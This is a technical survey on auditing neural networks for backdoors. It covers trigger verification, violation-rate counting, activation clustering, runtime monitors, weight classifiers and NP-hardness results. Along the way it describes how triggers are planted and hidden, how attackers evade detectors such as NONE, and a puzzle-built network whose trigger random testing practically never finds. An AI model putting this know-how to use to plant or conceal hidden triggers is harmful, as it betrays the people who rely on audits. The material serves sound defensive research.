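### Results on digit classifiers

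Pham and Sun first checked 51 networks trained on clean MNIST data, using 3 × 3 stamps, the first 100 test images and each of the ten target labels. They left out images that the network misclassified or that already had the target label. In 455 of the 510 cases (89%), the verifier proved that no stamp worked on all the remaining images. It succeeded for every target label on the six largest networks, including three convolutional ones and one with layers of 1,024 neurons, which took about four hours. This guarantee is weak, because a stamp that failed on only one of those images would still be an excellent backdoor.

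They then ran the full test on six networks, a small and a larger one for each of three activation functions (ReLU, sigmoid and tanh). The small networks had three hidden layers of ten neurons, and the larger ones had five layers of 50. With the best settings, θ = 0.9 and K = 5, the verifier certified both ReLU networks and the small sigmoid network for all ten labels, and the larger sigmoid network for nine. Verification took about half an hour for the small ReLU network and nearly six hours for the larger one, with ten labels running in parallel. For the larger tanh network, it reached the ten-hour limit in every setting.

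Lowering θ to 0.8 or raising K to 10 mostly led to more timeouts, as expected from the table of rounds. For the small sigmoid network at θ = 0.8, however, the verifier certified more labels with ten images per set than with five, probably because fewer sets ended without an answer.

To test the search for triggers, Pham and Sun trained 45 more networks on poisoned data. They stamped a white 3 × 3 square in one corner of 20% of the training images and gave those images a randomly chosen target label. The backdoor worked at least 80% of the time in 33 of the networks, and in all 33 the optimizer recovered the exact white square, in 50 seconds on average. These conditions were favorable because Pham and Sun ran the search only on images on which they already knew the square worked. An auditor would have to draw images at random, and the trigger might not work on some of them.

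### Working triggers in clean networks

In the small tanh network, which Pham and Sun had trained on clean data, the verifier found two triggers with success rates of at least 80%, one for label 2 and one for label 5. They suggest that the triggers may be universal adversarial perturbations, which are changes that fool a network on many inputs even though no one trained it to respond to them. Such perturbations can also occur in ReLU networks.

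An attacker could use such a trigger even though nobody planted it, as with the "natural" trojans in the TrojAI program. A proof that no stamp works rules out both planted and accidental triggers, but finding a trigger does not show that anyone planted it. In the poisoned networks, Pham and Sun could compare the recovered stamp with the white square they had used, whereas an auditor has no original to compare with.

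Wurm gives another reason a search might find triggers that nobody planted. Most searches let each pixel take any value in a range, even if real inputs can take only a few. Suppose a stamp covers one pixel z, and the score for class 1 is 1 when z is 0 or 1 but falls to 0 when z is 0.5. If the score for class 2 is always 0.5, setting z to 0.5 forces every input into class 2. That trigger cannot occur if real pixels can only be black or white. This is a less likely explanation for Pham and Sun's two triggers, since a grayscale pixel has 256 possible values and one of them is very close to 0.5. It matters more for inputs such as yes-or-no features. A proof that no trigger exists remains valid despite the extra values, because if no stamp works with arbitrary pixel values, none works with the permitted ones.

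### How many inputs are bad

A yes-or-no verifier gives the same answer for a network that fails in one tiny region of its input space as for one that fails on half its inputs. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) estimates how many inputs satisfy a condition instead of looking for one that does. Dividing that number by the number of possible inputs gives the probability that a uniformly random input satisfies the condition.

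Their tool, NPAQ, handles binarized networks, which have weights of +1 or −1 and step functions in place of ReLUs. It translates the network and the condition into a logical formula, randomly divides the formula's solutions into small groups, and counts the solutions in one group to estimate the total. With default settings, the estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. Serra and Ramalingam use parity constraints in a similar way to estimate the number of regions.

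Baluta and colleagues trained trojaned classifiers on MNIST digits shrunk to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels. Fixing the trigger's pixels left 2^96 possible images. NPAQ estimated the share of these that a classifier assigned to the attacker's target label. Baluta and colleagues compared this share with the attack's success rate on test images stamped with the trigger. The table shows four of the 60 results.

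| Hidden layers | Target digit | Training epochs | Success on test images | Share of all stamped images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 74.2% | 70.3% |
| 100 | 9 | 30 | 77.7% | 0.19% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 4 | 30 | 82.5% | 0.82% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 5 | 30 | 12.0% | 25.4% |

In the second row, the trigger works on most digits but on almost none of the 2^96 possible images. It is still dangerous, because nearly all of those images are random noise. A low share is weak evidence of safety unless the counted inputs resemble those the network will receive. Baluta and colleagues suggested giving likely inputs more weight but left that for future work. They also knew the trigger in advance, so their experiment measured known backdoors and did not search for unknown ones.

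For ordinary ReLU networks, *The #DNN-Verification Problem* defines the violation rate as the share of allowed inputs that break a specification. An exact algorithm runs a verifier twice on a box of inputs, once to look for a bad input and once to look for a good one. If both exist, it cuts the box in half and repeats the process on each half. Eventually every box is entirely good or entirely bad, and the algorithm adds up the sizes of the bad ones. This took more than three hours for networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and did not finish within 24 hours for networks with five inputs.

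CountingProVe is a faster method for estimating the rate. It samples some bad inputs, cuts the box so that about half of them lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count. After s cuts, each bad input has a 1 in 2^s chance of still being in the box, so multiplying the count by 2^s gives the right answer on average.

CountingProVe divides this estimate by 2^β, for some small β, to turn it into a lower bound. The expected result is then 2^(−β) times the true rate, so by Markov's inequality, the result of a single run exceeds the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β). The algorithm takes the lowest result of t runs, which is too high only if every result is, so the probability of an error is at most 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, that is 2^(−7), or less than 1%. Applying the same method to good inputs gives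 an upper bound on the violation rate.

On one ACAS Xu network, CountingProVe placed the violation rate for property 2 between 2.35% and 5.22% after four hours. An interval this wide can help compare networks that fail often, but it can't rule out a small trigger like the one in the corner-trigger network, where the inputs that produce outputs above 5 occupy only 0.29% of the square.

They also occur in one of its eight regions. Regions can differ enormously in size, so this count does not mean that an eighth of the network is bad. The folded network with 81 copies of the trigger has 81 times as many trigger regions, but their total area is the same. Volume also depends only on the function the network computes, so neurons that add regions without changing any output do not affect it.

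A probability measures how often a failure would occur by accident if the inputs follow the assumed distribution. It is much less useful for assessing deliberate attacks, since an attacker who knows where a trigger is can hit it every time, however small it is.

### Where the bad inputs are

Two networks with the same violation rate can fail on different inputs. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) therefore lists the safe areas of the input space, and the same approach can list the unsafe ones. These areas are boxes that can cover parts of many linear regions.

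Such a list could make a stamp easier to recognize. If a stamp works on every input, the unsafe inputs include a box that is narrow in the stamped coordinates and spans the full range of all the others. A scattered set of unsafe inputs with the same volume would not have this shape.

Exact listing takes too long, so Marzari and colleagues' method, ε-ProVe, relies on sampling. It tests n random inputs in a box. If all are safe, it lists the box as safe; if all are unsafe, it can list the box as unsafe. Otherwise it divides the box and tries again, down to a minimum width ε. If n random inputs are all safe, then at least a share R of the box is safe with confidence

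1 − R^n

Taking 919 samples is enough for 99% confidence that at least 99.5% of a box is safe. But in the corner-trigger network, there is about a 7% chance that all 919 samples miss the bad outputs and the method lists the whole square as safe. The guarantee would still be true, since 99.71% of the square is safe, but the auditor would have missed the trigger. With 20 inputs, sampling would almost certainly miss it. This kind of guarantee is more useful for finding large safe operating areas than for ruling out a tiny hidden trigger.

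### What a certificate covers

A backdoor certificate applies only to the triggers in its specification. If Pham and Sun's verifier rules out 3 × 3 stamps, a 4 × 4 stamp might still work. A certificate for a larger square also covers every smaller shape that fits inside it, but more free pixels loosen the bounds, so the verifier may not reach an answer.

A trigger also need not be a stamp. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* gives blending as an example:

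π(x) = (1 − α)·x + α·τ

Here τ is a pattern and α is a small constant, so the trigger changes each pixel slightly. Pham and Sun say that their constraints could cover blending if the auditor knows α, because the formula is linear. But the pattern can cover the whole image, which again loosens the bounds. Triggers that imitate reflections are harder still, because a verifier would have to model where the reflection falls in each image.

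Some backdoors affect only certain classes. If a stamp turns every 3 into an 8 but has no effect on other digits, it works on only about one in nine of the images that are not 8s, so a test for stamps that succeed 90% of the time would miss it. Pham and Sun's method can look for such a stamp by sampling only images of 3s, but covering every pair of source and target digits takes 90 tests instead of ten.

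*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that certifying a model against all small adversarial changes to its input also protects it from backdoors that work like universal perturbations. The guarantee does not cover semantic or physical backdoors, whose trigger may be an ordinary feature of the scene or a real object. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes using verifiers such as Reluplex to show that a hidden branch of a network stays off for all inputs close to a clean example. It warns that this approach misses composite triggers and does not yet scale to large models with many branches.

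Proving that no stamp makes a classifier output "8" does not rule out a stamp that makes it output "3", or one that causes mistakes without targeting a particular label. Pham and Sun note that their method could also check for a stamp that produces any wrong label, but the constraints would probably be harder to solve.

### From real numbers to the deployed program

Most verifiers prove claims about a function of real numbers, where the order of addition doesn't matter. A computer rounds its results, so the order can matter. With three significant digits, for example, 1 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

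The order in which a deployed network adds its terms can depend on the hardware, the software library and the batch size, and can even change between runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, where a verifier's bounds contain the exact real-valued output, from practical soundness, where the bounds contain whatever the deployed program computes. They showed that in some environments a deployed network can behave very differently from its real-valued model, and that none of the verifiers they tested could reliably rule this out.

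More precise arithmetic in the verifier does not help if the deployed program still rounds differently. If the program always adds in the same order, interval arithmetic gives valid bounds when it uses the same order, precision and rounding rules as the program. This method can fail if the order varies, because Szász and colleagues proved that bounds for one order do not always cover the others. They did not offer a verifier that solves this problem, and they expect any practical one to need strong assumptions about the environment.

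An auditor who wants a proof to apply to the deployed system therefore needs to know exactly which hardware and software it uses, and may have to repeat the verification when either changes. Bad inputs are much easier to check, because the auditor can run them on the deployed system.

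## What the regions of backdoored networks look like in experiments

Experiments have found that backdoors leave recognizable marks on the regions of many networks trained on poisoned data. Such marks could let an auditor search a network much faster by starting with the regions that look suspicious, and the auditor might not need a specification of bad outputs at all. But most of the marks show up only when someone runs triggered inputs through the network, and an auditor normally has no such inputs.

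### No direct comparison of regions

Nobody appears to have published the most direct experiment, which would be to train many networks on clean data and many on poisoned data, then compare the number, density and shape of their regions. Since a trigger barely changes the total number of regions, the comparison would also have to cover where the regions are.

Zhu and colleagues came closest to studying the regions of a backdoored network. They expected triggered inputs to cluster in particular areas of the input space or of a hidden layer's outputs. They sketched a small group of poisoned points with a different label from everything around it, but all their measurements came from clean networks. They bounded the number of regions around 1,000 training images, 1,000 test images and two sets of 1,000 random images, and repeated each experiment ten times. The same program could compare these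 bounds for images with and without the trigger in a poisoned network.

A fair comparison would also add the patch to the images given to a clean network, because an unusual patch might move an image into a part of input space with more or fewer linear regions even if nobody had trained the network to respond to it.

### Where the triggered inputs lie

Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Training with More Confidence*, started from the geometry of the trigger. If a stamp replaces some of the input values, the triggered version of an input x is

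(1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

where m is 1 for each value that the stamp covers and 0 for the others, t contains the stamp's values, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If there are three inputs and the stamp sets the third to 0.6, the triggered inputs are exactly the points on the plane where the third input is 0.6. A stamp that covers more values also produces a flat set, but one with fewer dimensions. Wang and colleagues call this set a hyperplane, although strictly it is one only if the stamp covers a single value.

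They proved that a backdoor is "complete" and "precise" exactly when this flat set is the network's only trojan region, meaning a set of triggered inputs that all receive the target label. Complete means that the stamp works on every input, and precise means that no other stamp has the same effect. The flat set can cross thousands of linear regions, as long as the target label has the highest score in each, so a trojan region doesn't have to be a linear region. The stamp, not training, makes the set flat. In a clean network, the same stamped images lie in the same flat set but keep their various labels.

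Real ReLU networks cannot normally be precise in this sense. Their outputs are continuous, so if a stamp value of 0.6 gives an input the target label by a clear margin, a value close enough to 0.6 does too. The inputs that get the target label therefore form a slab around the plane, much like the narrow box of unsafe inputs in the previous section.

Wang and colleagues plotted the area that poisoned networks assigned to the target label. The networks had five layers of 100 ReLU neurons and sorted points in the plane into five classes. The trigger set a point's second coordinate to 0.6. As they poisoned more of the training data, the attack succeeded more often and the area with the target label looked more like a band along that line. They plotted only poisoned networks, so the plots don't show how often a clean network has a similar band by chance.

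In another experiment, Wang and colleagues did compare a backdoored network with a clean one. They trained two copies of ResNet18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR10, and gave one a backdoor using a method that confines it to known neurons. Those neurons had clearly positive z values only in the backdoored copy, and only on triggered images. If a neuron is on for all triggered images, its boundary does not separate those images from each other. This is evidence that a backdoor can change activation patterns, but Wang and colleagues already knew the trigger and which neurons to examine.

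They used the finding to design a training method called NONE, which looks for neurons that are on for nearly all the training data, discards the training examples that produce outlying values in them, and resets those neurons before training continues. In tests of several attacks on four image datasets, NONE reduced the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 1.9%. But a patch of 20 × 20 pixels on a 32 × 32 image still worked 99.8% of the time. NONE would probably also miss a neuron like the one in the corner-trigger network, which is off for all ordinary inputs.

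In a further test, the attacker controlled the original training and penalized differences between the network's activations on clean and triggered images. With the strongest penalty, the attack still succeeded 94.9% of the time after Wang and colleagues applied NONE. NONE also requires the poisoned training data and the ability to retrain, so it can't be used to audit a finished network from its weights alone.

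### How linear the backdoor is

In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured two properties of ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR10. For linearity, they selected the 3% of neurons that contributed most on poisoned images and added random noise to the input of this sub-network. They measured how well a linear regression predicted the resulting changes in each layer's output, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect fit.

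To measure orthogonality, they computed the average gradient, the direction in which training would change the weights, separately for clean and triggered images. They reported the angle between the two gradients and treated about 70 degrees as nearly orthogonal. When the gradients are nearly orthogonal, learning the normal task does little to disturb the backdoor.

The table shows results after 100 epochs of training for nine of the 13 attacks measured. The other four had linearity scores of at least 0.99 and angles of 70 to 75 degrees.

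| Attack | Trigger | Linearity | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | None | 0.47 | 42° |
| BadNets | Small patch | 0.99 | 79° |
| Blend | Pattern blended into the image | 1.00 | 73° |
| Lira | Invisible noise | 1.00 | 73° |
| Reflection | Imitation reflection | 0.88 | 61° |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 0.82 | 65° |
| Instagram | Photo filter | 0.82 | 62° |
| DFST | Image filter | 0.79 | 64° |
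| SIG | Fence-like pattern | 0.77 | 72° |
| Composite | Combination of ordinary features | 0.68 | 43° |

The Reflection, WaNet, Instagram, DFST, SIG and Composite attacks all score below 0.9 on linearity. Zhang and colleagues write that these six also have angles below 65 degrees, but by their own figures SIG's angle is 72 degrees and WaNet's is slightly above 65. The Composite attack has almost the same angle as the clean network. The attack's trigger combines features that each occur in normal images, so the network probably uses many of the same neurons for both the backdoor and its ordinary task.

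A ReLU layer is exactly affine within a region, so noise can lower the linearity score only by pushing some neuron across its boundary. Neurons with large positive z values rarely cross. A high score therefore fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the backdoor's neurons are strongly on for triggered images. Triggered images can still lie in different linear regions, because the boundaries of the other 97% of neurons can separate them.

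An auditor needs triggered images to choose the neurons and cannot calculate the score without them. Zhang and colleagues give only one set of scores for clean training on CIFAR10 and do not show how much the scores vary between clean networks. An attacker can also change the measurements. When Zhang and colleagues trained a patch trigger to work on only one class of images, the angle fell to between 47 and 50 degrees, close to the clean network's, while linearity stayed at 0.95 or higher.

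After ten epochs, all 13 backdoor attacks already worked at least 93% of the time, while accuracy on clean images was still between 68% and 82%. This fits the earlier argument that a trigger needs few additional regions.

### Grouping training examples by their activations

Activation clustering looks for poisoned examples in the training set. It uses the numerical outputs of the last hidden layer, which contain more information than the on and off states. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, describe the procedure:

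1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the last hidden layer's outputs.
3. Separate the examples by the label that the network gives them.
4. For each label, compress the recorded outputs to about ten numbers per example and divide the examples into two clusters.
5. Decide whether either cluster contains poisoned examples.

The method relies on the network using different features to assign the same label to clean and poisoned inputs. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues added an image of a sticky note to pictures of stop signs and labeled those pictures as speed limit signs. The network classifies a real speed limit sign by its usual features and a poisoned example by the features of a stop sign together with the note, so the two produce different activations.

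On MNIST with 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the network's activations separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, while clustering the raw pixels gave only 58.6%. Clustering activations was 100% accurate in tests on traffic signs and movie reviews. The trigger in the reviews was a signature at the end of the text.

The algorithm always produces two clusters, even if all the data are clean, so the last step, deciding whether either cluster is poisoned, is important. Chen and colleagues tried three tests for this. A poisoned cluster is often small, but size can be misleading, since one poisoned class split 29% to 71% and some clean classes split 30% to 70%. Scores for how well the clusters were separated also overlapped, ranging from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones.

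The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify the examples in that cluster. Chen and colleagues divided the number of examples that received their original label by the number that received the most common other label. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

Zhang and colleagues later tried activation clustering on a wider range of attacks. On CIFAR10, it found at least 97% of the poisoned images for ten attacks and none for the other four. On a dataset of German traffic signs, it found all the poisoned images for eight attacks and none for five. Linearity doesn't fully explain these results. On CIFAR10, the method found every poisoned image from the SIG and WaNet attacks, which have fairly low linearity scores, but none from the Dynamic attack, which scores 0.99.

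Clusters also need not match activation regions. Two examples in the same region can have quite different outputs from the last hidden layer. Examples on opposite sides of a boundary can have almost identical outputs, so even a perfect cluster of poisoned examples might cover many regions.

### Grouping inputs by their affine maps

Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues use the local affine map more directly in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*. For each input, they find the map's coefficients and multiply each one by the corresponding input value to get that feature's contribution to the output. They then group inputs with similar contributions.

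In the corner-trigger network, the ordinary input (0.75, 0.75) has coefficients 2 and 3, so its contributions are 1.5 and 2.25. The triggered input (0.95, 0.97) has coefficients 102 and 103, so its contributions are about 97 and 100. Every triggered input has two contributions above 90, and no ordinary input has one above 3. Clustering would easily separate the two groups if the data included some triggered inputs.

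Høyheim and colleagues tested the method on an intrusion detector that classifies records of network traffic as benign or malicious. The detector has 121 inputs, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights. The trigger was a value of 66 for the feature TTL_max, the highest "time to live" among a connection's packets. In the original data, this value was always between 62 and 64. They added the trigger to 1% of the records and relabeled the malicious ones among these as benign. The trained detector recognized 91% of malicious traffic without the trigger but only 5% with it.

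The method found two main clusters among the records that the detector classified as benign. The smaller cluster contained 3,233 records, all with the trigger, while the larger one contained only three triggered records. TTL_max was the feature whose contribution differed most between the clusters, so the method identified the trigger as well as the records that contained it.

A second trigger used two features, setting TTL_max to 66 and TTL_min, the lowest value, to 61. 3,143 triggered records formed their own cluster, but 430 were in the main one, so the share in the separate cluster fell from 99.9% to 88%. Høyheim and colleagues suggest that the method might be less robust when a trigger uses several features, although they tested only one synthetic dataset.

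After finding the one-feature trigger, they removed weights that connected TTL_max to the first hidden layer and that triggered records commonly used. Without retraining, the detector then recognized about 91% of malicious traffic with or without the trigger.

The experiment was fairly easy in one respect, because no original record had a TTL_max of 66, and counting the values in the poisoned data would also have revealed something odd. A trigger made from an unusual combination of common values would be a better test. Høyheim and colleagues also had no detector trained on clean data for comparison, and they say their method cannot distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting. An analyst therefore has to judge whether there is a legitimate reason for a feature to matter so much.

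The calculation needs only a region's affine map and an input inside that region, so it would work on any region an auditor found by search. But without triggered data, the auditor would first have to find the trigger region.

### Flagging new activation patterns

Runtime monitors check inputs while a network is in use. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, store the pattern of on and off neurons in one layer near the output for every correctly classified training image, grouped by class. The monitor compares a new image's pattern with those stored for the predicted class and gives a warning if every stored pattern differs from it in too many neurons.

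The monitors covered a layer of 40 neurons in a network that classifies MNIST digits, and about 21 neurons for the stop sign class in a network that classifies German traffic signs. The table shows how the monitors reacted to ordinary validation images not used in training.

| Network | Allowed difference | Images flagged | Share of flagged images that were misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 neurons | 7.66% | 10.7% |
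| MNIST | 1 neuron | 2.01% | 21.9% |
| MNIST | 2 neurons | 0.6% | 31.7% |
| Traffic signs | 0 neurons | 32.92% | 10.1% |
| Traffic signs | 1 neuron | 15.0% | 19.4% |
| Traffic signs | 2 neurons | 7.08% | 41.2% |
| Traffic signs | 3 neurons | 4.58% | 54.5% |

The traffic sign monitor covered only about 21 neurons, but almost a third of the images had patterns that did not exactly match any it had stored. Two inputs are in the same activation region only if their patterns match in every layer, so the share of ordinary images that fall in regions without training data is probably much higher than these figures. Because ordinary images often fall in unfamiliar regions, doing so is weak evidence of a trigger.

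Cheng and colleagues designed the monitor to warn about unreliable decisions, so they count a warning as useful when the flagged image is misclassified. For someone looking for triggers, every warning about an ordinary image is a false alarm. If one input in 10,000 contained a trigger and the monitor caught every one, a false-alarm rate of 0.6% would mean about 60 false alarms for every trigger.

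Allowing more differences reduces false alarms but makes the monitor less sensitive. On MNIST, the monitor flagged about 69% of the network's mistakes when it allowed no differences, but only about 16% when it allowed two. Sensitivity to triggers could fall further. In the corner-trigger network, the trigger region has the pattern 1111 and the ordinary region next to it has 1110, so a monitor that had stored 1110 and allowed one difference would accept every triggered input.

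If the training data are poisoned, the monitor also stores patterns from examples that contain the trigger. The backdoored network gives these examples the labels that the attacker assigned, so the monitor counts them as correctly classified. New inputs with the trigger then resemble stored patterns. A monitor built from separate clean data would avoid this, but Cheng and colleagues did not test either version on backdoors.

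Later monitors have lower false-alarm rates. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses symbolic reasoning to build a monitor that warns only about inputs far from the training data. In a test with a vehicle, this monitor reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% and detected unfamiliar conditions, such as darkness or ice on the track, about as often as before. Some other monitors had no false alarms but rarely gave any warnings. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a monitor that instead records the range of each neuron's values. If clean data always left a trigger neuron at zero, a positive value would be outside its range, whatever the other neurons did.

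### Detection without triggered examples

The methods require different things from an auditor.

| Method | What the auditor needs besides the network |
|---|---|
| Activation clustering | The poisoned training set |
| Clustering of feature contributions | Data in which some inputs contain the trigger |
| Linearity score | Triggered inputs |
| Activation-pattern monitor | Training data, preferably clean, and each new input |
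| Weight classifier | Many similar networks known to be clean or backdoored |
| Trigger inversion | Usually some clean inputs |

Zhang and colleagues tested a weight classifier, which never runs the suspect network, on three kinds of trigger. For each kind, they trained 30 clean and 30 backdoored ResNet18 networks, then trained the classifier to tell them apart from their raw weights. On networks it had not seen, the classifier's AUROC was 1.00 for patches, 0.84 for blended patterns and 0.62 for warped images, which is not much better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to linearity, but the blended pattern was harder to detect than the patch despite having a slightly higher linearity score. Three kinds of trigger are too few to establish whether linearity explains the difference.

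The auditor also needs reference networks similar to the suspect one. If the suspect network has a different architecture or task, or if the attacker used a kind of trigger that the reference networks lack, the classifier may have learned the wrong signs. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) also shows that the marks of poisoned training can be absent when an attacker edits a network's weights directly.

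Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger by adjusting a pattern and a mask that determines where the pattern goes, until the network gives many inputs the same label when the pattern is applied. Pham and Sun's optimizer does something similar when their verifier finds a possible stamp. Zhang and colleagues tested an inversion program called Neural Cleanse, which flags a network if its anomaly score is above 2. It flagged the backdoored networks for 7 of 14 attacks on CIFAR10 and 9 of 13 on traffic signs, and correctly passed the clean network in each case. One of the CIFAR10 attacks it missed had a linearity score of 0.99 and a trigger that changes from image to image.

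The teams competing in TrojAI tried both weight analysis and trigger inversion on a larger scale. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis was fast and did best on smaller models when the teams had reference networks. It was much less effective on large, complex models because the backdoor's effect on the weights was too small to stand out statistically. Trigger inversion took more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. Methods that worked for one kind of task often failed on another, and the teams had to do significant work to adapt them.

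Weight analysis and listing regions therefore both work best on small networks. An auditor with suitable reference networks could use a weight classifier to decide which suspect networks to search first. A high score would not identify the trigger, but the auditor could then search for an input that produces a bad output. A low score would be weaker evidence, because the network might have a kind of backdoor that the classifier does not recognize.

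## Why no method can settle the question for every network

A ReLU network has finitely many activation patterns, and a linear program can check each one for a bad output, so an auditor with unlimited time would always get an answer. In practice, verifiers finish in seconds on some networks and run for hours without an answer on others. Results from complexity theory make it unlikely that any program will be fast on every network.

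Complexity theory studies which problems an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time is at most a fixed power of the input's length. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every yes-or-no problem whose "yes" answers are quick to check. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for counting the solutions of every such yes-or-no problem. Most computer scientists believe no NP-hard or #P-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

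### A network built from a logic puzzle

Researchers usually prove that a problem is NP-hard by translating a known NP-hard problem into it. Stargalla and colleagues start from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to some variables makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, and each clause joins variables or their negations with "or". For example, the formula

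(not x1) and (x1 or x2)

holds only if x1 is false and x2 is true. With 0 for false and 1 for true, its one satisfying assignment is (0, 1).

The network has one input for each variable. For each clause, a neuron in the first layer computes a penalty, which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The two penalties in the example are

max(0, x1) for "not x1"

max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) for "x1 or x2"

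These penalties are not enough, because the inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. No assignment satisfies all four of the clauses (x1 or x2), (x1 or not x2), (not x1 or x2) and (not x1 or not x2), but at (0.5, 0.5) all four penalties are zero. The network therefore also penalizes each input for its distance from the nearer of 0 and 1. Four more first-layer neurons per input compute this distance:

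d(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) + max(0, 2x − 2) − max(0, 2x − 1)

The second layer has a single neuron, which subtracts all the penalties from a small number ε. For n variables, ε is 1/(n + 1), so the example network computes

max(0, 1/3 − d(x1) − d(x2) − max(0, x1) − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2))

| Input | Distance penalty | Penalty for "not x1" | Penalty for "x1 or x2" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
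| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The same holds for any formula. If any input is at least ε away from both 0 and 1, the distance penalty alone is at least ε, so the output is zero. Otherwise, every input is less than ε from its value in some true-or-false assignment. If that assignment breaks a clause, each of the clause's parts, of which there are at most n, reduces the clause's penalty of 1 by less than ε. The penalty is therefore more than 1 − nε, which equals ε, and the output is again zero. At a satisfying assignment there are no penalties, so the output is ε.

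If no assignment satisfies the formula, the network outputs zero everywhere and has one linear region; otherwise it has at least two. In the example, the positive outputs around (0, 1) form six affine pieces, so the network has seven linear regions, counting the zero region. The output is positive on only 1/54 of the unit square.

This network is a hidden conditional, because it outputs zero unless its inputs come close to one particular combination. Deciding whether it has a second linear region is the same problem as deciding whether it has a trigger. With 20 inputs and one satisfying assignment, the positive outputs fill less than 10⁻⁴⁴ of the unit cube, so random testing would practically never find them. An auditor who recognized the design could instead try all of the roughly one million combinations of zeros and ones. With 300 inputs, there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations, too many to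 try. No individual weight would look unusual, since every weight is 0, ±1 or ±2.

### Results by definition and depth

How hard it is to detect a second region depends on which of the six definitions the auditor uses. For activation regions and proper activation regions, detection is trivial, because a second region exists whenever some first-layer neuron has a nonzero weight. The logic-puzzle network has many of these regions even if its output is always zero. The hardness result applies to the other four definitions, which depend only on the function the network computes.

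| Problem | Hidden layers | Definitions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a second region? | Any number | R1, R2 | Trivial |
| Is there a second region? | 1 | R3 to R6 | Polynomial time |
| Is there a second region? | 2 | R3 to R6 | NP-complete |
| Are there more than K regions, for a fixed K? | 2 or more | R3 to R6 | NP-hard |
| Exactly how many regions are there? | 1 | R1 to R6 | #P-hard |
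| Roughly how many regions are there? | 2 or more | R3 to R6 | NP-hard |

NP-complete means that the problem is NP-hard and that "yes" answers are quick to check. Here, two activation patterns are enough to prove a "yes" answer, because a program can compute their regions and confirm that both have full dimension and that their affine maps differ.

With one hidden layer, a program can look for a second linear region one boundary at a time. It groups the neurons that share a boundary and checks whether their bends cancel out, as they do in max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x everywhere. If they don't cancel, the function has a second region. One-layer networks are still hard to audit. Stargalla and colleagues cite a proof by Froese, Grillo and Skutella that it is NP-complete to decide whether such a network gives a positive output anywhere.

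Counting a ReLU network's linear regions exactly is #P-hard, even with one hidden layer. For example, suppose a network has three inputs and outputs the sum of max(0, x1 − x2), max(0, x2 − x3) and max(0, x1 − x3). Three neurons have eight conceivable patterns of active (1) and inactive (0), but if x1 > x2 and x2 > x3, then x1 > x3, so 110 cannot occur. Nor can 001, for a similar reason. The remaining six patterns correspond to the six ways to order three numbers. A larger network of this type can be represented as a graph, with a point for each input and an edge for each neuron, joining the two inputs it compares. The regions correspond to the ways of giving every edge a direction without creating a loop, and counting those is a known #P-hard problem.

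The earlier formula for one-layer networks gives eight regions here, which is wrong. The formula requires the boundaries to be in general position, but these three all meet along the line x1 = x2 = x3. The hard cases for one hidden layer are networks with many such coincidences.

Approximating the count can be just as hard. In a version with three hidden layers, each satisfying assignment produces exactly 2^n open connected regions, so a formula with k satisfying assignments gives a network with 1 + k × 2^n regions. Even distinguishing a network with one region from a network with 2^n + 1 is therefore NP-hard. Stargalla and colleagues prove a somewhat weaker result for two hidden layers by placing many copies of the puzzle side by side, each with its own inputs. They leave approximate counting for one hidden layer as an open problem. Serra and Ramalingam's fast estimates don't contradict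 these results, because their method relies on a mixed-integer solver that can take exponential time.

Knowing how many linear regions the clean network had, or even having a copy of it, doesn't remove the difficulty. If an auditor knows that the clean network had exactly 40 regions, deciding whether the suspect network has a 41st is still NP-hard in general. An auditor with a clean copy could subtract its output from the suspect's, which gives a third network that is zero everywhere only if the two agree on every input. A program can check this in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer, but a polynomial-time check for networks with two or more would again solve satisfiability. Comparing the weights directly is quick, but it shows that the networks agree only if the weights match, and networks with very different weights can compute the same function.

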